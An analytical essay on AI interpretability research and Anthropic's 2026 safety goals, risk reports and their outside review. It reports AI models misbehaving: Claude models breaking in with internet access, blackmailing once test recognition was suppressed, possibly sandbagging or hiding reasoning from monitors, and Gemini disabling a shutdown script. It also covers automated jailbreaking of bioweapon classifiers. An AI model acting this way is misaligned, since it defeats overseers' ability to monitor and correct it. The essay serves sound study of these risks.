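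Interpretability supports the argument at one point, where Anthropic has to show that the model didn't fool the company's tests. Anthropic doesn't think this evidence could establish the conclusion by itself, so "exploratory" is a fair description of it.

In its August report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covers the period up to 15 July, nine days before Anthropic identified the first break-ins.

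The central claim of Anthropic's risk report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the report's other claims would fail if this one did. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes the evidence as mostly tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions.

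A model with covert capabilities might recognise these tests and do badly on purpose. thezvi raises this objection but accepts that the evidence from natural language autoencoders "provides some reassurance". This seems about right, since unstated test awareness in 16 or 26 percent of cases is a problem, but having no estimate would be worse. The reassurance depends on how reliable the tool is, though, and a few weeks later Anthropic's own investigators treated the tool's results as weak evidence.

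thezvi also objects to the argument that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour in its records, since it hadn't noticed the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. He overstates this by writing that Claude had open internet access in all 141,006 runs. Those were the runs in which it could have had access, and Anthropic found three break-ins among them. The objection still stands without the larger number.

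The report's definition of misalignment gives interpretability a much larger role than its evidence does. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example because it is unethical or illegal. Anthropic suggests that such a person might need "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist", and adds that a misaligned computation doesn't have to be observable. Under this definition, a model that behaves perfectly could still be misaligned, and ruling that out would require tools that Anthropic doesn't claim to have.

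Outside reviewers have concentrated on other parts of the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March and thought it generally represented its evidence clearly. In May METR was more critical of the February Risk Report, finding that its section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. That criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff, not interpretability. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review, hadn't requested one of the August report when thezvi wrote about it.

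METR may come closer to answering the question in its investigation of the break-ins. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it wide access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information. In July Anthropic had also mentioned "sampling access", the ability to run the models and read their output. Neither description mentions access to activations. Without it, METR could repeat the behavioural experiments but could not check the 44 signals out of 234 for itself.

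## February to October 2026: a dated goal and its retirement

In February 2026 Anthropic set another interpretability goal. Unlike the 2027 goal, it had an exact deadline, 1 October 2026, and Anthropic published how confident it was. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal without saying whether it had succeeded.

### Public goals in place of commitments

The goal was part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which came out with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others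 carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with its Risk Reports and the roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It described these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and said it would openly grade its progress against them. It hoped that publishing the goals would act as a "forcing function" that pushed many departments to cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

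Anthropic promised in the policy to maintain the roadmap and to "provide updates on whether we achieve the goals", but it never promised to reach them.

### What Anthropic planned for 1 October

The goal was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document in which Anthropic explains what kind of entity it wants Claude to be and what principles it hopes Claude will follow. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the roadmap's old goals, contains the full text. One half of the goal was for Anthropic to keep the public version of the Constitution up to date and check a sample of its training data for conflicts with it.

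The other half concerned alignment assessments. Anthropic would use interpretability alongside other techniques, aiming for it to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that a model was aligned, probably by running its assessment on model organisms designed to fool it. It would complete these audits before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report.

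"Meaningful signal" could mean only that interpretability finds something behavioural tests missed. Anthropic had already managed that in 2025, when its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests and the model behaved worse. On a more demanding reading, the finding has to change what Anthropic concludes about a model. Suppose behavioural tests leave a 10 percent chance that a model is hiding something. Few people would call the signal meaningful if examining the model's internals moved this to 9 percent, but nearly everyone would if it moved to 2 percent or 60 percent. Anthropic didn't say how large a change would count. It also wrote only that it would "aim" for meaningful signal, so on a very literal reading it could meet the goal by trying.

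Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that it could achieve the non-interpretability parts of the alignment assessments and "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts. It also had moderate confidence in the half about the Constitution and training data.

Anthropic did not attach numbers to any of these words. If "moderate" means 65 percent and "high" means 90 percent, and the three parts succeed or fail independently, the chance of achieving all three was 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.9, or about 38 percent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, it could have been as high as 65 percent. Either way, a reader who accepted Anthropic's stated confidence in February should have expected a fair chance that at least one part would fall short.

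Anthropic also named two possible problems, both of effort and time. It had done only "several limited red-teaming exercises" and would need more to call its testing thorough, and using interpretability on a new model might take longer than the time available before release. It didn't mention that the techniques might give inconclusive answers, as they did when its researchers examined Mythos 5 after the break-ins.

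Anthropic changed the goal once before the deadline. It had planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". From 10 July, the 90 days ran from the deployment of a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it also gave the company more time, since training can take months. The company did not change the wording on interpretability.

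### The update of 19 October

| What Anthropic planned | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | It had done so and would continue |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards | It ran the check at first, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing |
| Assess models against the Constitution | Its automated assessment treats this as a core measure, and it reports the result for every model it assesses |
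| Get "meaningful signal" from interpretability | Interpretability had become "an important part" of its assessments, and all recent system cards included evidence from it |
| Thoroughly red-team its alignment arguments | It had done this with model organisms and published the findings, but less extensively than it had intended |
| Audit much more capable models before public release, and risky internal ones within a reasonable time | It didn't mention this |

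Anthropic's statement describes how much it uses interpretability, but the goal was about what interpretability adds. Every system card could include interpretability evidence that only repeated what the behavioural tests had shown. It also isn't clear that much had changed since February. When it set the goal, Anthropic wrote that its practices were "already fairly similar" to what it planned, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, covered both interpretability and model organisms.

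Anthropic could reasonably have argued that it had met the test, at least under the easier interpretation. Its natural language autoencoders had detected models' unstated suspicions that they were being tested, which no behavioural method could have done. Anthropic didn't argue this and hasn't explained why.

Anthropic came closest to reporting a miss when it admitted that its red-teaming had fallen short. The shortfall is surprising because red-teaming was presumably among the non-interpretability parts, in which the company had high confidence. It also matters for interpretability, because less red-teaming means less evidence about whether Anthropic is on course for its 2027 goal.

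Anthropic's reason for dropping the routine data check, that it duplicated other checks, is sensible as far as it goes. But the check could find only egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic also now regrets training Mythos 5 without the environments that teach a model its limits, and a check of existing data probably wouldn't reveal such an omission.

Anthropic said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it reflected on which goals are most effective for alignment, and that it would publish more of its thinking later. It kept only the 90-day limit for updating the Constitution. None of the five dated goals in the roadmap's list of 19 October is an alignment goal. One, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep comprehensive records of Anthropic's critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by models. This could help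 catch a misaligned model, but the goal doesn't explicitly include examining activations.

Parts of the retired goal remain in Anthropic's documents. In the roadmap, the company still expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams. It calls this one of the "goals listed above", although it is no longer listed. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force from July 2026, also includes alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" in the company's plan for that stage. According to a footnote, this part of the policy only summarises plans made elsewhere, so it probably doesn't preserve anything that Anthropic has dropped from the roadmap.

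### A goal with a yardstick

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had completed another roadmap goal nearly three months early. Its bug bounty programme pays outsiders to find jailbreaks that get past the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological weapons. The goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants together. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in this goal as well.

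It built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Across eight bounty questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

Luck is a poor explanation for this result. The 24 combinations aren't independent, because they reuse the same eight questions. But even if only the eight questions count as separate tests, a system no better than the best humans would win all eight about once in 256 attempts.

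The test still had weaknesses. Anthropic chose the exact comparison itself, since the original goal required only a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used only the biological classifiers. A system could also beat the best human on each question and still miss some of the many different jailbreaks that participants found. Anthropic declared success before it had published the detailed account it planned.

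Even so, people outside the company set the mark the system had to beat, and they had a financial reason to set it high. Anthropic could have done something similar for interpretability, for example by having two teams audit the same 24 model organisms and letting only one team read activations. If the team with access found six flaws that the other missed, and missed none that the other found, the chance of a result that favourable between equally good teams would be about 1 in 64. Anthropic had already compared an auditor with and without natural language autoencoders, but only on one model organism.

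### More precise than the 2027 goal, and easier

The five questions from the start make it possible to compare these two roadmap goals with Amodei's.

| | Detect most problems | Get meaningful signal | Beat the bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome defined? | No | The activities are, but "meaningful signal" isn't | Mostly |
| Date? | "By 2027" | 1 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Judge or measure? | None | Anthropic, with no measure | Anthropic, against outside participants |
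| Confidence? | None | "Moderate" | "Moderate" |
| Anything follows from a miss? | No | Anthropic must discuss it in a Risk Report | Anthropic must discuss it in a Risk Report |

The October 2026 goal is the more precise of the two interpretability goals. It set an exact day, specified which models Anthropic would audit and when, and separated the parts the company was sure of from those it wasn't. But it required far less than the other goal. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's auditor find the planted objective more often, which suggests they provide useful information, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

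Anthropic also set an exact day without saying what it would have to show on that day, so the exact date did not help anyone judge the outcome. A vaguer date and a required detection rate would have been easier to check.

### Who can change a goal

Anthropic allows itself to change the roadmap at any time, with the one restriction that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy does not name anyone who must approve changes to the roadmap.

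Anthropic had used this freedom before October. In May it moved a deadline for security research from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on more urgent security improvements. It had also promised either to set a new goal for how long it keeps customers' data or to announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. Anthropic gave its reasons both times, and both seem defensible.

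It is harder to judge whether Anthropic followed its own rule when it retired the alignment goal. Anthropic said it wants better goals, which is a reason the rule allows. But it also admitted that it had done less red-teaming than it intended, and its published explanation is too short for an outsider to tell whether it couldn't do more or chose to do other things.

The policy requires each Risk Report to cover changes to the roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals", so Anthropic has to discuss the retirement even if it doesn't consider that a failure. The company publishes these reports every three to six months, and the last one before the retirement came out on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

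### Grading its own homework

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends the approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, which were meant to make companies hurry to put protections in place. In his view, this never required ironclad commitments, because companies would be embarrassed to fall short.

This is plausible, and the jailbreak goal may be an example of it working. But embarrassment depends on somebody announcing a failure. Anthropic marks four of the five goals in its archive as completed, one as retired, and none as missed. A company that can retire a goal after its deadline without saying whether it was met has much less to be embarrassed about.

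In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published in March by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction to version 3 was rather negative, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. They came to think that the roadmap was valuable, because concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether a company's plans are realistic. They also preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep. But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so they concluded that for now it "will effectively be grading its own homework".

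What happened in October supports both parts of their view. Outsiders know that Anthropic did less red-teaming than it had intended only because of the roadmap, and they still don't know how large the shortfall was.

Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could at least commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its roadmap goals. That would be easier to check than "meaningful signal", though the dispute over OpenAI's promised computing power shows how precise such a pledge must be.

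The blogger thezvi was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and that, because Anthropic could change it at any time, everything depended on trust. In an earlier part of the same commentary, he argued that by rewriting the policy Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he gave it credit for saying so in advance. The same mixed verdict fits the retirement of the goal. Anthropic publicly admitted that it had fallen short on red-teaming, and it had no legal obligation to set the goal.

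The argument continued in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos and supporting export controls. That record is a fair reason to trust the company's intentions, but it helps less in judging whether a particular interpretability result was meaningful, since well-meaning people also overrate their own methods.

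Anthropic does sometimes revise its own safety assessments for the worse. In 2026 it discovered that it had run conversations with contractors without its bioweapon filters, a gap missing from its February Risk Report. The Next Web reports that the company then raised the risk rating it had published in February. It could do this only because it had found the gap, and it said it now thought other similar problems were more likely to exist.

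Outside graders can catch problems that a company's own staff would let pass. METR was able to judge one section of the February report inadequate partly because Anthropic had shared non-public material with it. But the policy doesn't normally require an outsider to grade the roadmap. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but this review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes". It could confirm that Anthropic posted an update on 19 October, but not whether interpretability had added anything. A full outside review of a Risk Report would cover the roadmap, but the policy requires one only if the Trust asks for it, or if the models are extremely capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

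When Anthropic retired the alignment goal, it set a new goal of publishing, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies with much deeper access than outside reviewers usually get. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November Amodei also called for a law giving such evaluators access like that of employees. Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

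## December 2025 to December 2026: laboratories revise the aim of full understanding

Anthropic's goal for 2027 is for interpretability to find most of the problems in a model. Many researchers had hoped to understand networks completely, which could let them rule problems out. Between December 2025 and December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from this aim. During that time, a researcher at OpenAI defended it, and one at the start-up Goodfire argued that it was much nearer than people thought.

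### Google DeepMind stops chasing complete reverse-engineering

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced on 1 December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that their team was no longer trying to work out a network's whole computation. They now wanted to work directly on problems that developers must solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, can arrive safely. By July 2025, when he recorded his interview with Wiblin, Nanda had already stopped hoping that researchers would fully reverse-engineer models.

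One reason was that models now showed hints of scheming, evaluation awareness and other behaviour that earlier models didn't have, so researchers could try their tools on something close to what worried them.

The other reason was disappointment with the ambitious work, including the team's own. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with significant error, which showed "no signs of going away". Features can overlap across several layers as well as within one. A modern agent writes long chains of reasoning, picks its words partly at random and calls outside tools, so there is far more computation to explain than in a single prediction. Different teams' lists of features for the same model also disagreed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

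Self-repair is a less obvious obstacle. Researchers often switch off part of a network to find out what it does, but later parts sometimes compensate. Suppose part A adds 10 points to the score of the right answer and part B adds 2. When a researcher switches A off, B's contribution rises to 9. The total drops only from 12 to 9, and the researcher concludes that A hardly matters.

The Google DeepMind team called full understanding one bet among several and thought an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It didn't claim that full understanding was impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. It wanted to judge ambitious work by what it makes possible rather than by how small its copying error is.

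### How a proxy task makes progress checkable

The team starts from what it calls a North Star, a stepping stone towards safe AGI, such as being able to detect deception in future systems. Nobody can test that yet because the systems don't exist, so the team chooses a proxy task that it can try on a current model and score. For deception, the task might be to catch models lying when asked whether they faked a test. For hidden goals, it might be to uncover a goal that somebody else planted, as Anthropic's auditing teams did in 2025.

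The rule for choosing a proxy task is that success on it should make researchers believe they are closer to the North Star. In 2024 the team had measured its sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Cutting the error from 30 to 25 percent would count as an improvement, but nobody knew what an auditor could do at 25 percent that was impossible at 30. Detecting harmful requests was a much more informative test because it compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, and the autoencoder did worse.

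The team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved almost perfectly until researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. Jack Lindsey's team did this with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the direction for "this is a test", Claude misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, gave no better results.

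The 8 percent isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the vector only partly removed Claude's recognition of the test. Some other vectors stopped Claude from mentioning tests at all without making it blackmail anyone, so a researcher who had tried only those might have concluded that the model was fine. Choosing the vector that produces the most blackmail would be no better, because the aim is to measure the model's behaviour, not to cause it.

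Understanding can also be a proxy task if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false. If a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, deleting that direction should make it comply with harmful requests. Google DeepMind wants such predictions stated in ordinary terms. "Steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this feature seems to represent evaluation awareness", because a sceptic can check whether blackmail increases without accepting any claims about features.

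A proxy can also mislead. Suppose that 70 out of 100 lying models write something like "I should lie now" in their reasoning, and a detector scores 70 percent by learning to look for that. If the next generation of models writes less down, the detector will catch almost nothing, although its score on the old benchmark won't have changed. The team therefore recommends regularly asking how the proxy could stop tracking the real goal.

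Proxy tasks have a defined outcome and a way to measure it, which most statements about interpretability lack, but they don't set a year for reaching that outcome. The team tries to learn within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and suggests extending an exploration only once. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that is useful within two to five, because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive by then. The team uses these limits to choose projects, not to forecast what interpretability will achieve.

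### Reading the reasoning first

Once the team has a task, it tries the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation.

The team read Gemini's chain of thought and never examined its activations. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the team changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

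Written reasoning can be false, so changing the prompt made the explanation much more convincing. The test didn't completely rule out self-preservation, since a model trying to keep running might still obey a firmer order. But the team got a plausible answer with little effort, and it no longer believes that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. It argues that both can mislead, and that rigour comes from researchers trying to prove themselves wrong.

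This is a large concession for anyone hoping to verify alignment by examining a model's internals. Examining them was appealing because a model could fake its answers more easily than its computations. The shutdown case doesn't refute that reasoning, because Gemini wasn't trying to fool anyone.

### What curiosity can't promise

Some readers thought the team had given up too much. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one commenter argued that researchers can almost never predict how a great discovery will be useful. The commenter said Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would benefit the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that some people think such improvements can substantially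 reduce the risk.

The obvious weakness of the argument from Newton is that people whose curiosity led nowhere are forgotten. But the team leaves room for curiosity and cites Lindsey's group as a success. One project there began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two of trying things, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. Only then could they ask something testable, such as whether keeping activations high along that direction made the model harder to jailbreak.

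Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during research. Google DeepMind thinks this approach suits a group with excellent judgement and early access to new models, but is riskier for everyone else. A laboratory that works this way can't sensibly announce what it will find by a given date.

### Gao's defence of the ambitious version

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, soon defended the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He said in a comment that this was his personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

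Gao's first argument compares full understanding to a debugger. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values, guessing, and trying again, but each attempt gives only a little information, and some of it misleads. A debugger shows the program's internal state as it runs, and can reveal all at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would do the same for questions such as whether a model is scheming, where outward behaviour fits more than one answer.

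He also expects AGI to be very different from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, like software repaired by changing settings at random. Developers who know why a method works have a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

Gao agrees with Nanda that researchers need measurable results, but thinks the ambitious work already has them. One measure tests a written description of when a feature is active. Researchers predict the feature's activations from the description and put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. If the description is complete, the model performs as well as before. This is much stricter than OpenAI's 2023 test, which only measured whether the predicted and real values rose and fell together.

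Another measure, causal scrubbing, tests explanations of circuits. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter at certain points in the network. Researchers replace the activations at those points with activations from other inputs, and if the explanation is right, the network's behaviour stays the same.

On the strongest measures researchers can devise, every existing technique scores "precisely zero". Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, and says it must use weaker measures until techniques improve. This is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence for judging progress, because a technique halfway to full understanding and one that will never get there would both score zero on the strongest measures.

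### Models trained to be readable

His best evidence comes from models that he and his colleagues trained to have simple circuits. In an ordinary network, a neuron may take input from thousands of others, which is too many for anyone to follow. If training forces nearly all the weights to zero, each neuron has only a few inputs, and a person can read them.

Gao compares the results with a well-known circuit from 2022, which explained how a small language model identifies the recipient in a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to…". That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it left out the network's neurons. The new models handle behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons,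 and a person can often understand the circuit within a day.

In a stricter test of these circuits, his team replaced everything outside the circuit with average values from the model's whole training data, instead of averages from examples of the task, and the model still showed the behaviour.

But the team built new models rather than taking an existing one apart, and Gao only guesses that it could adapt the method to existing models. A neuron picked at random from a sparse model isn't nearly as readable as those in the chosen circuits, and an auditor looking for something hidden would need to read both kinds. Gao accepts that the approach can't reach the largest models by itself, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that models designed to be readable will become cheap enough.

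Gao's answer is to work up to larger models one step at a time. Researchers would learn a lot about how to make a readable GPT-2 by building a fully readable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. They might find patterns that recur in larger models and use them to make the method more efficient.

Gao writes that the field is "poised" to make much more progress "in the next few years", and gives no other time scale. Like Olah in 2023, he presents this as a hope, and he allows that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible. A sympathetic commenter was more specific, saying that people should call an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI researchers.

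Another commenter asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it looks unattainable, because a model contains far more detail than a person can keep in mind. Perhaps the person could answer one question at a time, looking things up as needed, but a perfect answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which again means accounting for all the detail. The remaining option is to accept answers that are much more reliable than those from other methods, and the commenter didn't see why anyone would still call that ambitious.

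This is a good objection to the name, but a weaker one to the research. The commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. For verification, though, the second step matters most. Whether a model ever deliberately deceives is a single question, but answering it with certainty requires understanding the whole network.

### Cammarata looks again at the cat and car neuron

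In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that researchers had been wrong about the main obstacle. He had co-written the 2020 paper that named superposition, the idea that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons to save space. Its best-known example was a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the passages that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says he had seen the images for this neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common, which was a V shape.

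He says the same image network has over a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and that he knows of nobody who had noticed them. In a large language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded text and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the encoded strings contained "pr" words and the Bengali was also connected to "pr".

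Cammarata calls the usual pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and then extends to related things. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

Concepts that share a neuron under superposition may be unrelated, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because the network treats them as similar. An auditor would much prefer recursive generalization, because related meanings are easier to guess from the ones already known.

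Cammarata attributes earlier findings that neurons had no clear meaning to poor tools, poor explanations and poorly trained networks. He argues that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

### Ninety percent of neuron poles

Cammarata's main figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two poles, because each sign may mean something different. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are "not yet understood".

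He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and promises more detail in a companion paper. The results also seemed to differ little between models that use all of their neurons on every token and models that use only selected groups of them.

The estimates come from what he calls preliminary audits, and they depend on judgements about what counts as one job. When Cammarata is stuck on a difficult neuron, he asks how he would describe it without naming groups of things. This probably helps him see what a V-shape neuron does, but it may also lead people to see a common theme where there isn't one. One of his examples is a neuron for feeling righteous when a bargain purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. A description that elaborate could be a real discovery or an ingenious way of joining unrelated examples.

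Researchers could test for this with fake neurons, made by mixing examples from two real neurons chosen at random. Suppose the auditors found one main job for 60 percent of the fakes. If they made this mistake equally often with real neurons that have unrelated jobs, a pass rate of 90 percent would mean that about 75 percent of real neurons had one main job, since 75 + 0.6 × 25 = 90. If they found one main job for hardly any of the fakes, the 90 percent figure would be about right. Gao's substitution test would be stricter, because it would show whether the descriptions are good enough for the model to run on.

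thezvi warns against treating the figure as a jump from 1.7 percent of neurons to 90, because the numbers don't measure the same thing. The same goes for OpenAI's 2023 scores, since predicting a neuron's activity token by token is a much harder test than finding its one main job.

### What the neurons would give an auditor

If Cammarata is right, the old hope of listing everything in a network becomes more realistic, because neurons would make up most of the list.

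The remaining few percent still matter. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so the 2 to 4 percent that researchers don't understand is 40,000 to 80,000 poles. If a piece of deceptive reasoning runs through 20 poles and the gaps fall at random, the chance that researchers understand all 20 is between 44 and 67 percent. The chance that all 20 have only one main job is 12 percent.

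Cammarata responds by comparing the work to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece you place limits what the neighbouring pieces can be, so the last pieces should be easier than the first. He thinks that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that worry people. A researcher looking for "deception" starts with a vague idea and many neurons whose function is unknown, while the real building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers can discover only by examining the network.

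The jigsaw argument is plausible if the missing pieces are scattered, but weaker if they are hard to understand for a common reason, such as involving things people have no words for.

Nanda's standard is lower and falls far short of verifying that a model is safe. Wiblin introduced his interview with Nanda by saying that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help developers "muddle through" if they combine it with other techniques. That would catch about 81 percent of what the model is thinking at any moment. Cammarata's figures, if they hold up, suggest that researchers could get close to that with the neurons alone.

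Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will dominate. He thinks the neuron layers are fairly tractable, but expects researchers to need other methods for the attention heads and for the running total that passes between layers. A complete list of neuron meanings would not explain either of those.

### "Possibly in the near term"

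Cammarata ends his argument with a forecast he labels "highly speculative". He suggests that studying a network's own neurons might be most of what researchers need, and that interpretability might be far more tractable than they had assumed, "possibly in the near term". He gives no year or probability. He concludes more firmly only that researchers should include neurons among the things they study, which would hold even if the 90 percent figure were 60 percent.

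Goodfire's published aims don't make the forecast more definite. Its *intentional design*, about using interpretability to shape what models learn, calls this "a long-term north star" and says the company has only started on a very long research effort, neither of which is a deadline.

The most excited replies came from people who don't work on interpretability. roon, who works at OpenAI, thought the post might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history and let alignment become "a 'normal science'". Evžen Wybitul said that half the people he followed were OpenAI staff outside interpretability who treated the post like the second coming of Christ, and the other half were interpretability researchers, including Gao, who said it was fine.

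Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, first wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, writing that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what it means. In 2024, Ball had suspected that people might never explain neural networks in a way that satisfies them. If someone does explain them that well, he thinks developers could switch off a model's tendency to cheat and watch for deception while people use it.

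thezvi ended up in the middle. He thinks the work is an important update about how these models form and operate, assuming that it checks out, but that it doesn't show interpretability will soon be solved. This seems right. The claim that most neurons have a central meaning is new, and other researchers can test it on Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download. Whether those meanings add up to an explanation of what a model does is the problem that Bricken and colleagues had already called a fundamental barrier in 2023.

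### Anthropic's team turns to the next 18 months

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team had historically been a long-term agenda of "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team now concentrates on research that it believes is likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

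One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly do their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, and will need methods that inspect activations directly.

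This would also weaken the simple approach that worked for Google DeepMind in 2025. The team was able to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model's written reasoning clearly showed its confusion. A later model might disable the same shutdown script without writing anything useful about why.

Recent incidents are another reason. After the break-ins of 2026 and a separate incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic had to work out and publicly explain what its models were "thinking" when they acted. Lindsey rightly regards this as a natural question for interpretability, but the tools can't necessarily answer it, and the readings of Mythos 5's activations had been inconclusive.

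The team also wants to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, during training and use, and to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's alignment. Such predictions would suit proxy tasks well, because researchers could write them down before the training run and compare them with the result.

Counted from the date of the update, the 6 to 18 months run from June 2027 to June 2028. Lindsey uses this window to describe the kind of research the team prefers, without tying it to a particular result. A single useful investigation would also satisfy "likely to impact AI safety work." The window still shows how far the planning has moved since April 2025, when Amodei was betting on a reliable "MRI for AI" in 5 to 10 years.

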